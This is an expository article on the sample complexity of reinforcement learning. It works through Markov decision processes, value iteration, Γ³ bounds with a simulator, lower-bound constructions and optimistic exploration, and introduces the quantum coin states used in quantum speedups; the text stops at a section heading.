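# The sample complexity of reinforcement learning and the quantum speedups proven for it

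## Decision problems, samples and quantum states

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and observing what the environment does next and what reward it receives. Over time, it settles on behaviour that earns more reward. The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of such observations a learner needs before it behaves almost as well as possible. This number matters because observations can be expensive, slow or unsafe. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising as examples. Quantum computers allow a different kind of observation. *Quantum Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Wang, Sundaram and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for some versions of the problem, a learner using this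 kind needs far fewer observations.

Early theorems about reinforcement learning algorithms mostly showed that the learner would eventually reach the best behaviour if it tried every action in every situation infinitely often. At the end of the 1990s, Kearns and Singh gave the first bounds for a finite amount of experience in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*. They studied both Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, and methods that first estimate a model of the environment, and found that the two need roughly the same amount of data. Kakade's doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), examined how much data a learner needs. Kakade noted that the literature still had no formal definition of sample complexity, and that the answer depends strongly on how the learner can access the environment and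 on what counts as success.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions. In state s the learner picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

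A machine that is either working or broken provides an example with two states and two actions that can be worked out by hand. While the machine works, the operator can run it hard, for a reward of 1, or gently, for a reward of 0.9. Gentle running never breaks it. Hard running breaks it with probability p, which is 1/2 for now. When the machine is broken, either action earns nothing and repairs it by the next step.

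A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always run gently". Comparing policies requires a single number for a stream of rewards that may never end. The common approach is to weight a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The value v(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards. The quantity q(s, a) is the same expected sum when the learner first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

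Since no reward exceeds 1, no value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This bound is the effective horizon, Γ, which measures roughly how many steps ahead still matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook draft by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), also describes Γ as the average number of steps in a process that stops after each step with probability 1−γ. The expected total reward of that process, without discounting, equals the discounted value of the original one.

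Set γ = 1/2 to keep the arithmetic short. Gentle running earns 0.9 at every step, so its value from the working state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. From the broken state the same stream starts one step late and is worth half as much, 0.9. Hard running takes a small equation:

v(working) = 1 + ½ · [½ v(working) + ½ v(broken)], with v(broken) = ½ v(working).

Substituting the second part into the first gives v(working) = 1 + ⅜ v(working), so v(working) = 1.6. Gentle running is the better policy, although hard running gives a larger immediate reward.

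The equation for hard running is an instance of a general pattern. The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the average value of wherever one lands. For the best possible values, which carry a star, the pattern is the Bellman equation:

q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v∗(s′), where v∗(s) is the largest q∗(s, a) over all actions a and the sum runs over next states s′.

In the example, q∗(working, gentle) = 0.9 + ½ · 1.8 = 1.8, and q∗(working, hard) = 1 + ½ · (½ · 1.8 + ½ · 0.9) = 1.675. An optimal policy takes the action with the larger q∗ in each state. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a single policy of this kind, with no memory and no randomness, is best from every state, so the learner loses nothing by ignoring more elaborate policies.

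Many papers drop the discount and end the task after a fixed number of steps, the horizon H. The best action can then depend on how much time is left. In the last step the operator should run the machine hard, because a breakdown can no longer reduce later rewards. One step earlier, gentle running is worth 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 and hard running only 1 + ½ · 1 = 1.5. Working backwards from the end in this way gives the exact optimal policy after H rounds.

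### Value iteration with known probabilities

The discounted problem has no last step to work backward from, so value iteration starts with a guess and improves it. It sets all values to zero, uses the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to compute new values, and repeats with those. For the machine, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | v(working) | v(broken) | Better action while working | Largest error |
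|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | hard | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | gentle | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | gentle | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | gentle | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 0.85 | gentle | 0.05 |

The first round looks only one step ahead and gives the wrong action, but the second gives the right one. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which is ½ here, and the same bound holds for every MDP. If we put two different guesses into the Bellman equation and compare the results for each action, the rewards cancel. Averaging over next states and choosing the best action cannot enlarge the biggest difference between the guesses, and the factor γ shrinks it. The update leaves the true v∗ unchanged, so when one of the guesses is v∗, the difference is the other guess's error.

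If the iteration starts from zero, the error is at most Γ at first and at most γ^k Γ after k rounds, so Γ · ln(Γ/ε) rounds bring it below ε. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that is about 690 rounds. Papers usually shorten this to "about Γ rounds", leaving out the logarithm.

A policy chosen from estimated values can lose more than the error in those estimates. Suppose the estimates of q for the working machine are 1.74 for hard running and 1.735 for gentle running. Each is off by only 0.065, but the errors reverse the order of the two actions, and the resulting policy loses 0.2, about three times the error. The loss is larger because the policy repeats the mistake whenever the machine is working. Agarwal and colleagues show that an error of e in q can reduce a policy's value by at most 2eΓ. Value iteration can compensate with a few more rounds, for a total of Γ · ln(2Γ²/ε), or about 1,220 in the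 case above. The extra factor of Γ is a much bigger problem for a learner that needs more samples to improve its accuracy.

### Samples and the guarantee

Everything so far assumed that the operator knows p. In the learning problem, the operator knows the states, actions, rewards and discount but not the transition probabilities. A sample is one observed transition, consisting of a state, an action and the next state drawn by the environment. One hard run of the working machine gives one sample, which for learning p is equivalent to one flip of a biased coin.

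For general p, hard running is worth 4/(2+p) from the working state, which exceeds gentle running's 1.8 only when p is below 2/9. The learner therefore only has to decide whether p is above or below 2/9, and a wrong choice near 2/9 loses little. At p = 1/4, for example, hard running is worth 1.78, a loss of 0.02. For this reason, the usual target is an ε-optimal policy, one whose value is within ε of the best from every state. With ε = 0.05, both policies are ε-optimal at p = 1/4, but only gentle running is at p = 1/2.

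The guarantee needs a second tolerance, δ, because samples can mislead by chance. Even at p = 1/2, the machine survives ten hard runs in a row with probability 1/1,024, and a learner that sees such a streak will reasonably conclude that hard running is safe. No finite number of samples rules this out, so the guarantee allows the learner to fail with probability at most δ. The sample complexity is the number of samples the learner needs to output an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1−δ. Chi and colleagues give bounds that depend on δ only through a logarithm, so making failure much less likely takes relatively few extra samples. Improving accuracy takes many more. With a simulator, the best possible sample complexity is about SAΓ³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε roughly quadruples the number of samples.

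Papers measure ε on different scales. Most let values range from 0 to Γ, so an ε of 1 is a loose requirement when Γ = 2 and a strict one when Γ = 1,000. Kakade instead divides all values by Γ, so that they lie between 0 and 1 and ε is a fraction of the maximum. When Γ = 100, an ε of 0.01 on Kakade's scale is equivalent to an ε of 1 on the usual scale. The same theorem can therefore contain different powers of Γ under the two conventions.

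### Three kinds of access

Simulator access, which papers call a generative model, lets the learner choose any state and action and receive a next state drawn from the true probabilities. In the example, the operator could test hard running on a working machine as often as desired. Kakade considers this a much stronger assumption than having to learn by acting in the environment, but a much weaker one than knowing the probabilities. Kearns and Singh used a variant in which one call returns a next state for every state-action pair, so each call counts as SA samples. They chose it to separate how well a learner explores from how well it uses what it has found, which earlier theory had treated together.

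In live interaction the learner has to reach a state before it can try anything there. With the machine, for example, every breakdown forces a repair step that reveals nothing about p. This problem is much worse in larger environments, where, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, acting at random does not gather information quickly enough. The learner commonly acts in K episodes of H steps each and returns to a starting state after every episode, which makes T = KH samples. In a harder version, which Kakade also treats, the learner has a single unbroken chain of experience and is never returned to a starting state. Mistakes during learning may also count, in which case researchers measure regret, the total reward lost compared with acting optimally from the start.

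With recorded data, the learner chooses nothing and receives a log of someone else's actions and their results. If the previous operator always ran the machine gently, the log contains no information about p, however long it is. A bound for this kind of access therefore has to include some measure of how well the log covers the actions a good policy would take. The guarantee is usually weaker too. For a simulator, Chi and colleagues ask for a policy within ε of the best from every starting state, but for live and recorded data they ask for this only on average over starting states.

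### Counting samples and counting time

The number of samples and the number of computing steps are separate measures. Value iteration with known probabilities uses no samples, but Agarwal and colleagues count about S²A arithmetic operations per round, which is ten million for 1,000 states and 10 actions. A learner might also need few samples but an enormous calculation to use them.

The two counts are linked when the environment is a program. In chess, Go or backgammon, the rules are fully known, and the player is limited by computing power rather than information. Kakade observes that a sample then takes only as long as simulating a move, so for any method that works by simulation, the number of samples is a lower limit on the total work. That limit would not apply to a method that could reason directly from the rules. This matters for the quantum results because the simplest justification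 for quantum access, and the one Wang and colleagues rely on, is that the environment is a program whose source code is available. In that case, a quantum learner saves computation rather than interaction with an unknown environment.

### A coin as a quantum state

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. The quantum counterpart, a qubit, has a state of the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The symbols |0⟩ and |1⟩ stand for the two ordinary values, and the amplitudes α and β are numbers, possibly negative or complex, with |α|² + |β|² = 1. When both amplitudes differ from zero the state is a superposition. The coin that decides the fate of the hard-run machine, with 0 for "still working" and 1 for "broken", becomes

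√(1−p)|0⟩ + √p|1⟩.

If the probability p of a breakdown is 0.01, its amplitude is 0.1. Quantum methods for estimating averages use this difference between a probability and its square root.

A learner cannot read the amplitudes directly and must measure the state to get information. Ronald de Wolf's lecture notes, *Quantum Computing* (2019), state that each outcome appears with a probability equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude. Measuring the coin state therefore gives 0 with probability 1−p and 1 with probability p, as an ordinary coin flip does. The measurement also destroys the state. After the outcome 1, the qubit is in state |1⟩, which does not depend on p, and a second measurement gives 1 again. Another flip requires a new coin state, so a learner that measures each coin state as soon as it arrives needs as many of them as a classical learner needs flips.

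Any advantage has to come from what happens before the measurement. The operations available there are reversible, meaning that each has an inverse that undoes it exactly. Let U be the operation that prepares the coin by turning |0⟩ into √(1−p)|0⟩ + √p|1⟩. We can choose U so that it turns |1⟩ into −√p|0⟩ + √(1−p)|1⟩. U acts on each part of a superposition separately, and the results add up. Its inverse, U†, always takes the coin state back to |0⟩, whatever p is. This fails if the coin is measured before U† is applied. For p = 1/2, applying U† to the measured coin and measuring again gives 0 only half of the time.

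The minus sign in U produces effects that ordinary probability cannot. If p = 1/2 and U is applied twice to |0⟩ without measuring in between, the contributions to |0⟩ are ½ and −½, which cancel, while the contributions to |1⟩ are both ½ and add up to 1. The outcome is therefore always 1, whereas an ordinary fair coin is as random after two flips as after one. Scott Aaronson's thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, traces the strangeness of quantum mechanics to this interference, which is possible because amplitudes can cancel, while probabilities are never negative and can only add up. For the same reason, the states √½|0⟩ + √½|1⟩ and √½|0⟩ − √½|1⟩ differ even though measuring either one gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If one applies U† before measuring, the first always gives 0 and the second always gives 1.

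In an environment with many states, the coin becomes a superposition in which each possible next state s′ has amplitude √p(s′|s, a). Wang and colleagues stress that this superposition corresponds to one sample from the distribution, not to a written description of the distribution. Doriguello (2026), in *Improved Quantum Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Under a Generative Model*, states explicitly that measuring the part that holds s′ returns each next state with probability p(s′|s, a). Doriguello's algorithms require not only copies of this superposition but also the operation that prepares it, called the transition oracle, and that operation's inverse.

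## Learning from a simulator: the classical count

With a simulator, the minimum number of draws needed is about SAΓ³/ε². The factor SA arises because draws for one state-action pair give no information about the others, and the factor 1/ε² is usual when estimating an average from random draws. The factor Γ³ is harder to explain. The most obvious method needs Γ⁷, and researchers took about twenty years to reduce the exponent to 3.

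The counts below are for an environment with 100 states, 100 actions and γ = 0.99 (so Γ = 100), with a target of ε = 0.1. They leave out constants and logarithms until the lower bound is stated.

### Plain value iteration

Each round of value iteration needs the average value of the next state, Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′), for every state-action pair. A learner that does not know p can draw m next states from the simulator and average v over them. If the sampled values lie in a range of width R, then by Hoeffding's inequality their average differs from the true mean by more than R · √(ln(2/δ)/2m) with probability at most δ. Values range from 0 to Γ, so the error is about Γ/√m.

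These errors build up over the rounds. If each round adds an error of η and the discount multiplies earlier errors by γ, the total error stays below η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ηΓ. To finish within ε, the learner therefore needs an accuracy of ε/Γ in each round, which takes m = Γ²/(ε/Γ)² = Γ⁴/ε² draws per pair. With about Γ rounds and SA pairs, the total number of draws is SAΓ⁵/ε². In the example, this means 10¹⁰ draws per pair in each round, and 10¹⁶ altogether.

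The learner cannot simply reuse the same draws in every round. Hoeffding's inequality requires the function v to be fixed before the draws are made, but from the second round on, v depends on the earlier draws. Fresh draws in each round avoid the problem but increase the number of samples by a factor of Γ.

### Monotonicity: from good values to a good policy

SAΓ⁵/ε² draws are enough to estimate the values to within ε, but they may not be enough to find a good policy. A policy based on values that are off by e can lose up to 2eΓ. To guarantee an ε-optimal policy, the learner has to estimate values to within about ε/Γ, which multiplies the number of draws by Γ². Doriguello arrives at Γ⁷ for plain value iteration by this reasoning, which gives 10²⁰ draws in the example.

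Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process*, avoid the loss with a technique called monotonicity, which comes from an earlier paper by four of the same researchers. Their algorithm stores a value v(s) and an action π(s) for every state and follows two rules:

- After estimating an average, it subtracts the largest error the estimate is likely to have. The result may be too low but, with high probability, is never too high.
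- It replaces the stored value and action of a state only if the new value is higher. Otherwise it keeps both.

Together these rules guarantee that, in every state,

v(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′|s, π(s)) v(s′).

The inequality holds at the starting point v = 0 because no reward is negative. When a state's value has just changed, the inequality holds for that state because the new value came from an estimate that was not too high, and the values on the right have not fallen since. It still holds for the unchanged states because it held before and the right-hand side cannot have fallen.

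The inequality bounds v(s) from above by what the policy earns in one step plus the discounted stored value of the state it reaches. Applying the same bound to that state, then to the one after it, and so on, gradually replaces the stored values with rewards the policy earns. In the limit, v(s) ≤ v^π(s), where v^π is the true value of the policy π. No policy beats the optimum, so v ≤ v^π ≤ v∗. If v is within ε of v∗, then v^π is too, because it lies between them.

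In the machine example with p = 1/2, always running hard has a value of only 1.6, so under these rules the stored action must be "gentle" once the stored value of the working state exceeds 1.6. The subtraction increases the number of draws by only a constant factor, so 10¹⁶ draws now suffice for an ε-optimal policy as well as for good values.

### Variance reduction: estimating the main term once

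Plain value iteration estimates nearly the same averages again in every round, because v changes little from one round to the next. Sidford and colleagues instead divide the work into epochs, each of which halves the error. Suppose that an epoch starts with values v₀ within u of the optimum. In a later round with values v, the algorithm splits the average it needs into two parts:

Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) = Σ p(s′|s, a) v₀(s′) + Σ p(s′|s, a) [v(s′) − v₀(s′)].

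The first part stays the same throughout the epoch, so the algorithm estimates it once. Its terms range up to Γ and the estimate has to be accurate to about u/Γ, which takes Γ⁴/u² draws per pair. The algorithm estimates the second part with fresh draws in every round, but monotonicity keeps v between v₀ and v∗, so v − v₀ lies between 0 and u. Estimating the second part to within u/Γ therefore takes u²/(u/Γ)² = Γ² draws per pair, whatever u is, and Γ rounds take Γ³.

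An epoch therefore takes about Γ⁴/u² + Γ³ draws per pair. Reducing the error from 100 to 0.1 takes ten epochs, each with a main term four times as large as the one before, so the last epoch accounts for most of the draws. In the example, the last epoch's main term is about 10¹⁰ draws per pair, while the differences take about 10⁷ over all ten epochs. The total falls to SAΓ⁴/ε², or 10¹⁴ draws.

### Total variance: why errors add up slowly

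The last surplus factor of Γ comes from two pessimistic assumptions. Hoeffding's inequality allows for next-state values that spread over the whole range from 0 to Γ, and the analysis so far has assumed that they do so at every step. The values can spread this widely at some steps, but not at every step of a trajectory.

Bernstein's inequality uses the actual spread. If σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value, the average of m draws has an error of about σ/√m, plus a smaller term of order Γ/m. The resulting error in the value of a state is the discounted sum of the one-step errors along the trajectory that follows, or roughly

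(1/√m) · (σ₀ + γσ₁ + γ²σ₂ + …),

where σₜ is the spread at the state reached after t steps. If every σₜ could be as large as Γ, this sum would be Γ², and the count would stay at Γ⁴/ε².

The σₜ are limited because the total discounted reward is itself a random quantity between 0 and Γ, so its variance is at most Γ². That variance obeys an equation much like the Bellman equation. Write V(s) for the variance of the total reward from state s under a fixed policy. It has one part that comes from not knowing which state will be next, and another that comes from everything afterwards:

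V(s) = γ²σ(s)² + γ² Σ p(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′).

For the machine that always runs hard, with γ = 1/2 and p = 1/2, the next state is worth 1.6 or 0.8 with equal probability. The standard deviation is 0.4, so the first term of the equation is ¼ · 0.16 = 0.04. The broken state always leads back to the working one, so V(broken) = ¼ V(working). Solving the equation gives V(working) ≈ 0.047. Most of the uncertainty about the total comes from the next step here, because the discount is steep.

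Unrolling the equation shows that the discounted one-step variances along a trajectory add up to the variance of the total, which is at most Γ². If we ignore the discount within the first Γ = 100 steps, their variances add up to at most 10,000, an average of at most 100 per step. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the 100 standard deviations then add up to at most 100 × 10 = 1,000, which is Γ^1.5, rather than the 10,000 from the pessimistic analysis. Each later block of 100 steps counts only about 37% as much as the one before, so including the later blocks changes only the constant.

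The accumulated error is thus about Γ^1.5/√m, so m = Γ³/ε² draws per pair bring it down to ε. In the example, that is 10⁸ draws per pair.

| Method | Draws for an ε-optimal policy | S = A = 100, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain value iteration | SAΓ⁷/ε² | 10²⁰ |
| With monotonicity | SAΓ⁵/ε² | 10¹⁶ |
| With variance reduction as well | SAΓ⁴/ε² | 10¹⁴ |
| With the total-variance argument as well | SAΓ³/ε² | 10¹² |

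The complete algorithm of Sidford and colleagues combines all three techniques. Its bound is SAΓ³/ε² multiplied by two logarithmic factors. If each draw takes constant time, the running time is of the same order as the number of draws, and the algorithm stores only about SA numbers. The count is optimal only for ε below 1, because estimating the differences between rounds takes Γ³ draws per pair even when the target is loose. At ε = 10, a tenth of the largest possible value in the example, the main term is only 10⁴ draws per pair, but the differences still require 10⁶.

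The same arguments work for tasks that end after H steps. *A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way* (Ambainis, Doriguello and Lim, 2025) describes how the count's dependence on H falls from H⁵ to H⁴ and then to H³. The main term is different at each of the H steps, but the learner can use one batch of draws to estimate all H terms. If the transition probabilities also change from step to step, the learner has H times as many distributions to learn, and the best count the paper lists is SAH⁴/ε².

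### Solving an estimated model

A simpler alternative to this kind of value iteration, which doesn't explicitly estimate p, is to draw n next states for every state-action pair, treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and solve the resulting MDP. The total-variance argument first produced Γ³ for this approach, which is called model-based or plug-in. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that SAΓ³/ε² draws, times a logarithm, suffice to estimate q∗ to within ε when ε is below 1. The best previous upper bound was Γ⁴, and the best lower bound was Γ². They also raised the lower bound to Γ³, although that bound's proof later turned out to have gaps. They credit the equation for the variance to Sobel (1982) and to Munos and Moore (1999).

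Azar and colleagues analyze the model-based approach, which uses a single batch of draws, by comparing the true and estimated models on the true optimal values v∗. The learner does not know v∗, but v∗ does not depend on the draws, so the standard inequalities apply without the fresh draws that value iteration needed in every round. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an error of Γ²/√n, hence Γ⁴/ε² draws per pair. Bernstein's inequality with the total-variance argument reduces this to Γ³/ε².

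This reasoning covers q∗ but not the learner's final policy. Sidford and colleagues point out that converting the estimate into a policy in the usual way loses a factor of Γ in accuracy, which raises the guaranteed count to Γ⁵. A longer version of the work, published in 2013, gives Γ³ for policies, but only for ε up to about √(Γ/S). That limit is 1 in the example but would be 0.01 with a million states.

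The chosen policy depends on the draws, so it may look good in the estimated model because of chance errors in the sample. In 2020, Agarwal, Kakade and Yang found a way to handle this dependence. To check the draws made in a state s, they replace s by a dead end with a fixed value u. The optimal values in this altered model do not depend on the draws made in s, so Bernstein's inequality applies to them. If u equals the optimal value of s in the estimated model, the two models have the same optimal values. Since the right u depends on the draws, they check a grid of possible values. This extended the guarantee to ε up to √Γ.

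In the same year, Li, Wei and colleagues covered the full range of ε, up to the trivial value Γ, in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. Their version adds small random amounts to the rewards before solving the estimated model, or uses a conservative planning method. The full range matters when draws are scarce. With Γ = 10 and ε = 1, the formula gives 1,000 draws per pair even if there are a million possible next states. The estimated model then assigns probability zero to almost all of them and describes the environment very poorly. It can still produce a good policy, because the learner needs accurate averages of the values, not accurate individual probabilities.

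Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that the random changes to the rewards are unnecessary. Their *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) removes the last unneeded logarithms from the upper bound, those of Γ or 1/ε, which came from the grid of values u. The new proof uses only two values. If one inserts a guess u for the value of s into the Bellman equation for s, the difference between the two sides rises steadily with u, so bounding it at one guess below the right value and one above also bounds it in between. The upper bound is now a constant times SAΓ³/ε² · log(SA/δ) for every ε up to Γ. It applies to every policy that is close enough to optimal in the estimated model, whichever planning method is used.

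### Why fewer draws cannot suffice

To show that no algorithm can do better, it is enough to find environments that are hard for all of them. The standard one has two states. In the first, every step earns a reward of 1, and the process stays there with probability p. Otherwise it falls into the second state, which earns nothing and has no way out. With a single action, the value of the first state satisfies v = 1 + γpv, so

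v = 1/(1 − γp).

Learning v amounts to learning the bias p of a coin. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.990 gives a value of 50.25 and p = 0.991 gives 52.88. These values differ by more than 2, so an estimate of v accurate to within 1 is enough to tell the two coins apart.

The coins are hard to tell apart. In 10,000 flips, the first leads to 100 falls on average and the second to 90. The random variation in each count is about 10, as large as the difference, so with far fewer flips the counts would overlap almost completely.

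A proof has to exclude every possible way of analysing the flips, not just counting falls. It uses the relative entropy between two coins,

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)),

which measures how much evidence one flip of coin p gives, on average, against coin q. The evidence from independent flips adds up, and no processing can increase it. The learner's final answer is itself like the flip of a coin. It is "0.991" with probability at least 1−δ if that is the truth, and with probability at most δ if the truth is 0.990. After n flips, therefore,

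n · kl(0.991, 0.990) ≥ kl(1−δ, δ).

The relative entropy is at most (p−q)²/(q(1−q)), which is about 0.0001 for these coins. For δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2.65, so the learner needs at least 26,000 flips. If the learner is allowed to fail more often, this minimum falls toward the rough estimate of 10,000.

The general case shows where the powers of Γ come from. Near p = γ, the value v is about Γ/2 and changes with p at a rate of γv², or roughly Γ²/4. Two coins whose values differ by 2ε therefore differ in p by about 8ε/Γ². The evidence per flip is the square of this difference, 64ε²/Γ⁴, divided by p(1−p), which is about 1/Γ because falls are rare. That gives 64ε²/Γ³, so the learner needs about Γ³/(64ε²) flips. Wang and colleagues use the same MDP but set the difference in p at 3ε/Γ², which separates the values by only about 0.75ε, while they state 2ε. Replacing 3 with 8 repairs the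 proof for all but the largest ε and changes only the constant.

The two-state MDP also shows that the bound from the total-variance argument can't be improved by more than a constant factor. With p = 0.99, the discounted one-step standard deviation in the first state is about 5, and the process stays there for about 50 discounted steps. The standard deviations therefore sum to about 250, a quarter of Γ^1.5.

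### Many states and actions

With one action there is no policy to choose, so we now give the first state A actions, each with its own coin. One coin, in an unknown position, comes up "stay" with probability 0.991 and the others with probability 0.990. A policy that always picks one of the others earns 50.25 instead of 52.88, so a learner that must come within 1 of the optimum has to find the better coin. Flipping one coin gives no information about the others, so the learner needs on the order of 10,000 flips of each. Wang and colleagues then place S/2 copies of this MDP side by side. Because an ε-optimal policy must be good from every starting state, the learner has to solve all the copies, and the bound becomes a constant times SAΓ³/ε². This bound holds even for learners that decide what to sample next based on earlier results.

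This construction has S states with A actions each. The one Azar and colleagues used in 2012 has the right number of state-action pairs, but most of its states offer only one action. Zurek and Chen also found two gaps in the 2013 version of that proof. The proof assumes that the estimate for one pair can depend only on draws from that pair, but all pairs in the construction share one unknown parameter, so draws from any pair are informative about the others. It also treats the errors for different pairs as independent given the number of draws from each, which can fail if the learner uses earlier draws to choose later ones. The Γ³ is not in doubt, because Wang and colleagues and, in 2020, Feng and colleagues derived it in other ways.

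The gaps do affect a logarithm. A learner that examines SA coins has SA chances to be misled by a lucky streak. To keep the total risk at δ, it can limit the risk for each coin to δ/(SA), which multiplies the flips by log(SA/δ). Zurek and Chen prove that this factor is unavoidable if the learner fixes the number of draws for each pair in advance. In their hard environments, every rewarding state has a moderately good default action, and one hidden pair among (S−1)(A−1) candidates is slightly better. Any near-optimal policy, even a randomised one, reveals the hidden pair. A learner that adapts could stop flipping coins that already look bad, and for such learners the lower bound of Feng and colleagues contains only log(1/δ).

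Upper and lower bounds therefore agree up to constants for learners that fix their draws in advance, but the constants are large. For the example with 100 states and 100 actions and a failure probability of 1%, the upper bound of Zurek and Chen guarantees success after about 2 × 10¹⁶ draws. Their lower bound shows that the hardest environments of this size require at least 1.7 × 10⁸. The figure of 10¹² lies between these bounds, but they differ by a factor of about 100 million, so the true requirement remains uncertain. The theory does establish how the requirement grows. In the worst case, doubling Γ multiplies it by eight, whatever the algorithm.

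### Average reward without a discount

Some tasks run indefinitely and have no natural discount. The usual goal is then the highest average reward per step, and ε measures the loss per step. In the count, a property of the environment called the bias span, written B, replaces the effective horizon. It is the largest difference in total reward between starting states under the best policy. If the machine always runs gently, it earns 0.9 per step. Starting broken loses it one step's reward, so B = 0.9.

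Zurek and Chen show that, when B is at least 1 and the draws are again fixed in advance, the best possible count is a constant times SAB/ε² · log(SA/δ). Their upper bound requires that the learner knows a limit on B and that the environment is weakly communicating, which means that the learner can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

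The first power of B follows from the discounted result. One can solve the average-reward problem by introducing a discount with a long effective horizon Γ. A loss of ε per step then corresponds to a loss of about εΓ in discounted value. Zurek and Chen refine their discounted bound by replacing one of the three factors of Γ with the span of the optimal values, which is of order B. The count becomes SABΓ²/(εΓ)², and Γ cancels. Removing the logarithms also helped because the artificial horizon has to grow as ε shrinks, so a bound containing log Γ would have left an extra log(1/ε) in the result.

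A learner that does not know B can solve the estimated model for average reward directly. The count is then SAD/ε², up to the logarithm. Here D is the diameter, the longest expected time to get from one state to another when the learner uses the fastest policy for that trip. D is at least the span of the bias and can be much larger.

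## Learning by acting or from recorded data

Without a simulator, the learner cannot choose which states it samples. A learner that acts in the environment needs only slightly more samples in the worst case than it would with a simulator, as long as it explores systematically. The usefulness of recorded data depends on which states and actions it covers.

### The combination lock

The standard example of a hard-to-explore environment is a combination lock with H positions. Each episode starts at the first position. At each position, one of the A actions is right and moves the learner to the next position, while any other jams the lock until the episode ends. The learner receives a reward of 1 for taking the right action at the last position, and no reward otherwise.

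With A = 2 and H = 30, there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) sequences of actions, and only one opens the lock. A learner that acts at random therefore needs about a billion episodes on average to see its first reward. Choosing the actions that have earned the most so far does not help either, because every action has earned zero until then.

A learner that seeks out untried actions needs at most 62 episodes if it knows that outcomes are not random. The lock has 30 positions and one jammed state, each with two actions, so there are 62 state-action pairs. One trial of each pair is enough, and in every episode the learner can follow the part of the path it has already found and then try a new pair.

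The search is short because the lock has few states. If every sequence of actions led to a different state, there would be a billion final states, and the learner would have to try them one by one. The lower bounds that Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) prove in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* likewise become exponential in H when the environment branches like a tree for more than a third of the episode.

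### Three measures of success

Researchers use three different numbers to judge a learner that acts in the environment:

- Kakade's thesis counts the steps on which the learner's current policy is not ε-optimal. For episodic tasks, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues count episodes instead.
- Regret adds up the losses themselves. Each episode contributes the best possible expected reward minus the expected reward of the policy the learner used.
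- The sample complexity ignores rewards along the way and counts only the samples or episodes before the learner outputs an ε-optimal policy.

A learner can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the best policy earns 1 per episode, ε = 0.05, and learning lasts a million episodes. A learner that immediately settles on a policy earning 0.96 has no bad episodes by Kakade's count, but its regret is 40,000. Another learner plays the best policy except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it experiments and earns nothing. Its regret is 1,000, but its bad episodes would never stop if learning continued, so Kakade's count has no finite limit. A third learner experiments in every episode and earns nothing. It could output the best policy after a thousand episodes and still have a regret of a million, because it never uses that policy.

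### An optimistic algorithm, step by step

Most algorithms with good guarantees for live learning are optimistic, which means that they value each action as highly as the data still allow. A clear example is UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which Azar, Osband and Munos published in 2017. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, describe it for an environment whose transition probabilities may change from step to step. In each episode, the learner does the following:

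1. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step. Call this number n.
2. It estimates the probabilities of the next states from the observed frequencies.
3. It adds a bonus of 2H · √(ln(SAHK/δ)/n) to each reward.
4. It plans backwards from the last step, as if the estimates and the enlarged rewards were correct, and caps every value at H.
5. It follows the resulting policy for one episode and records what happens.

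The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality and covers the likely error in the estimated average of the next state's optimal value. For the 30-step lock, with a million episodes and δ = 0.01, the bonus falls to 30 after about 100 visits and to 1 after about 93,000. It shrinks this slowly because the algorithm must also work when outcomes are random, so the bonus has to allow for unrepresentative samples.

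In the lock, an untried action at position 20 has a large bonus. Planning propagates this bonus back to the first position, so the learner deliberately heads for position 20, which random exploration cannot do.

The guarantee relies on the planned value being, with high probability, at least as high as the true optimum. The regret of an episode is then at most the planned value minus the policy's true value. This difference comes from bonuses and estimation errors at the state-action pairs the policy visits. When it is large, the learner has just collected data where data were scarce; otherwise, the policy is nearly optimal.

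The regret is roughly the sum of the bonuses. The i-th visit to a combination of state, action and step adds about H/√i, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n. In K episodes the learner makes KH visits to the SAH combinations. The sum is largest when each combination gets an equal share of K/(SA) visits, which makes it about H · SAH · √(K/(SA)), or √(SAH⁴K). A full proof of this rate also has to control the estimation errors. Bonuses based on Bernstein's inequality, together with the total-variance argument from the simulator setting, reduce the rate to √(SAH³K).

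### From E³ to the best possible rate

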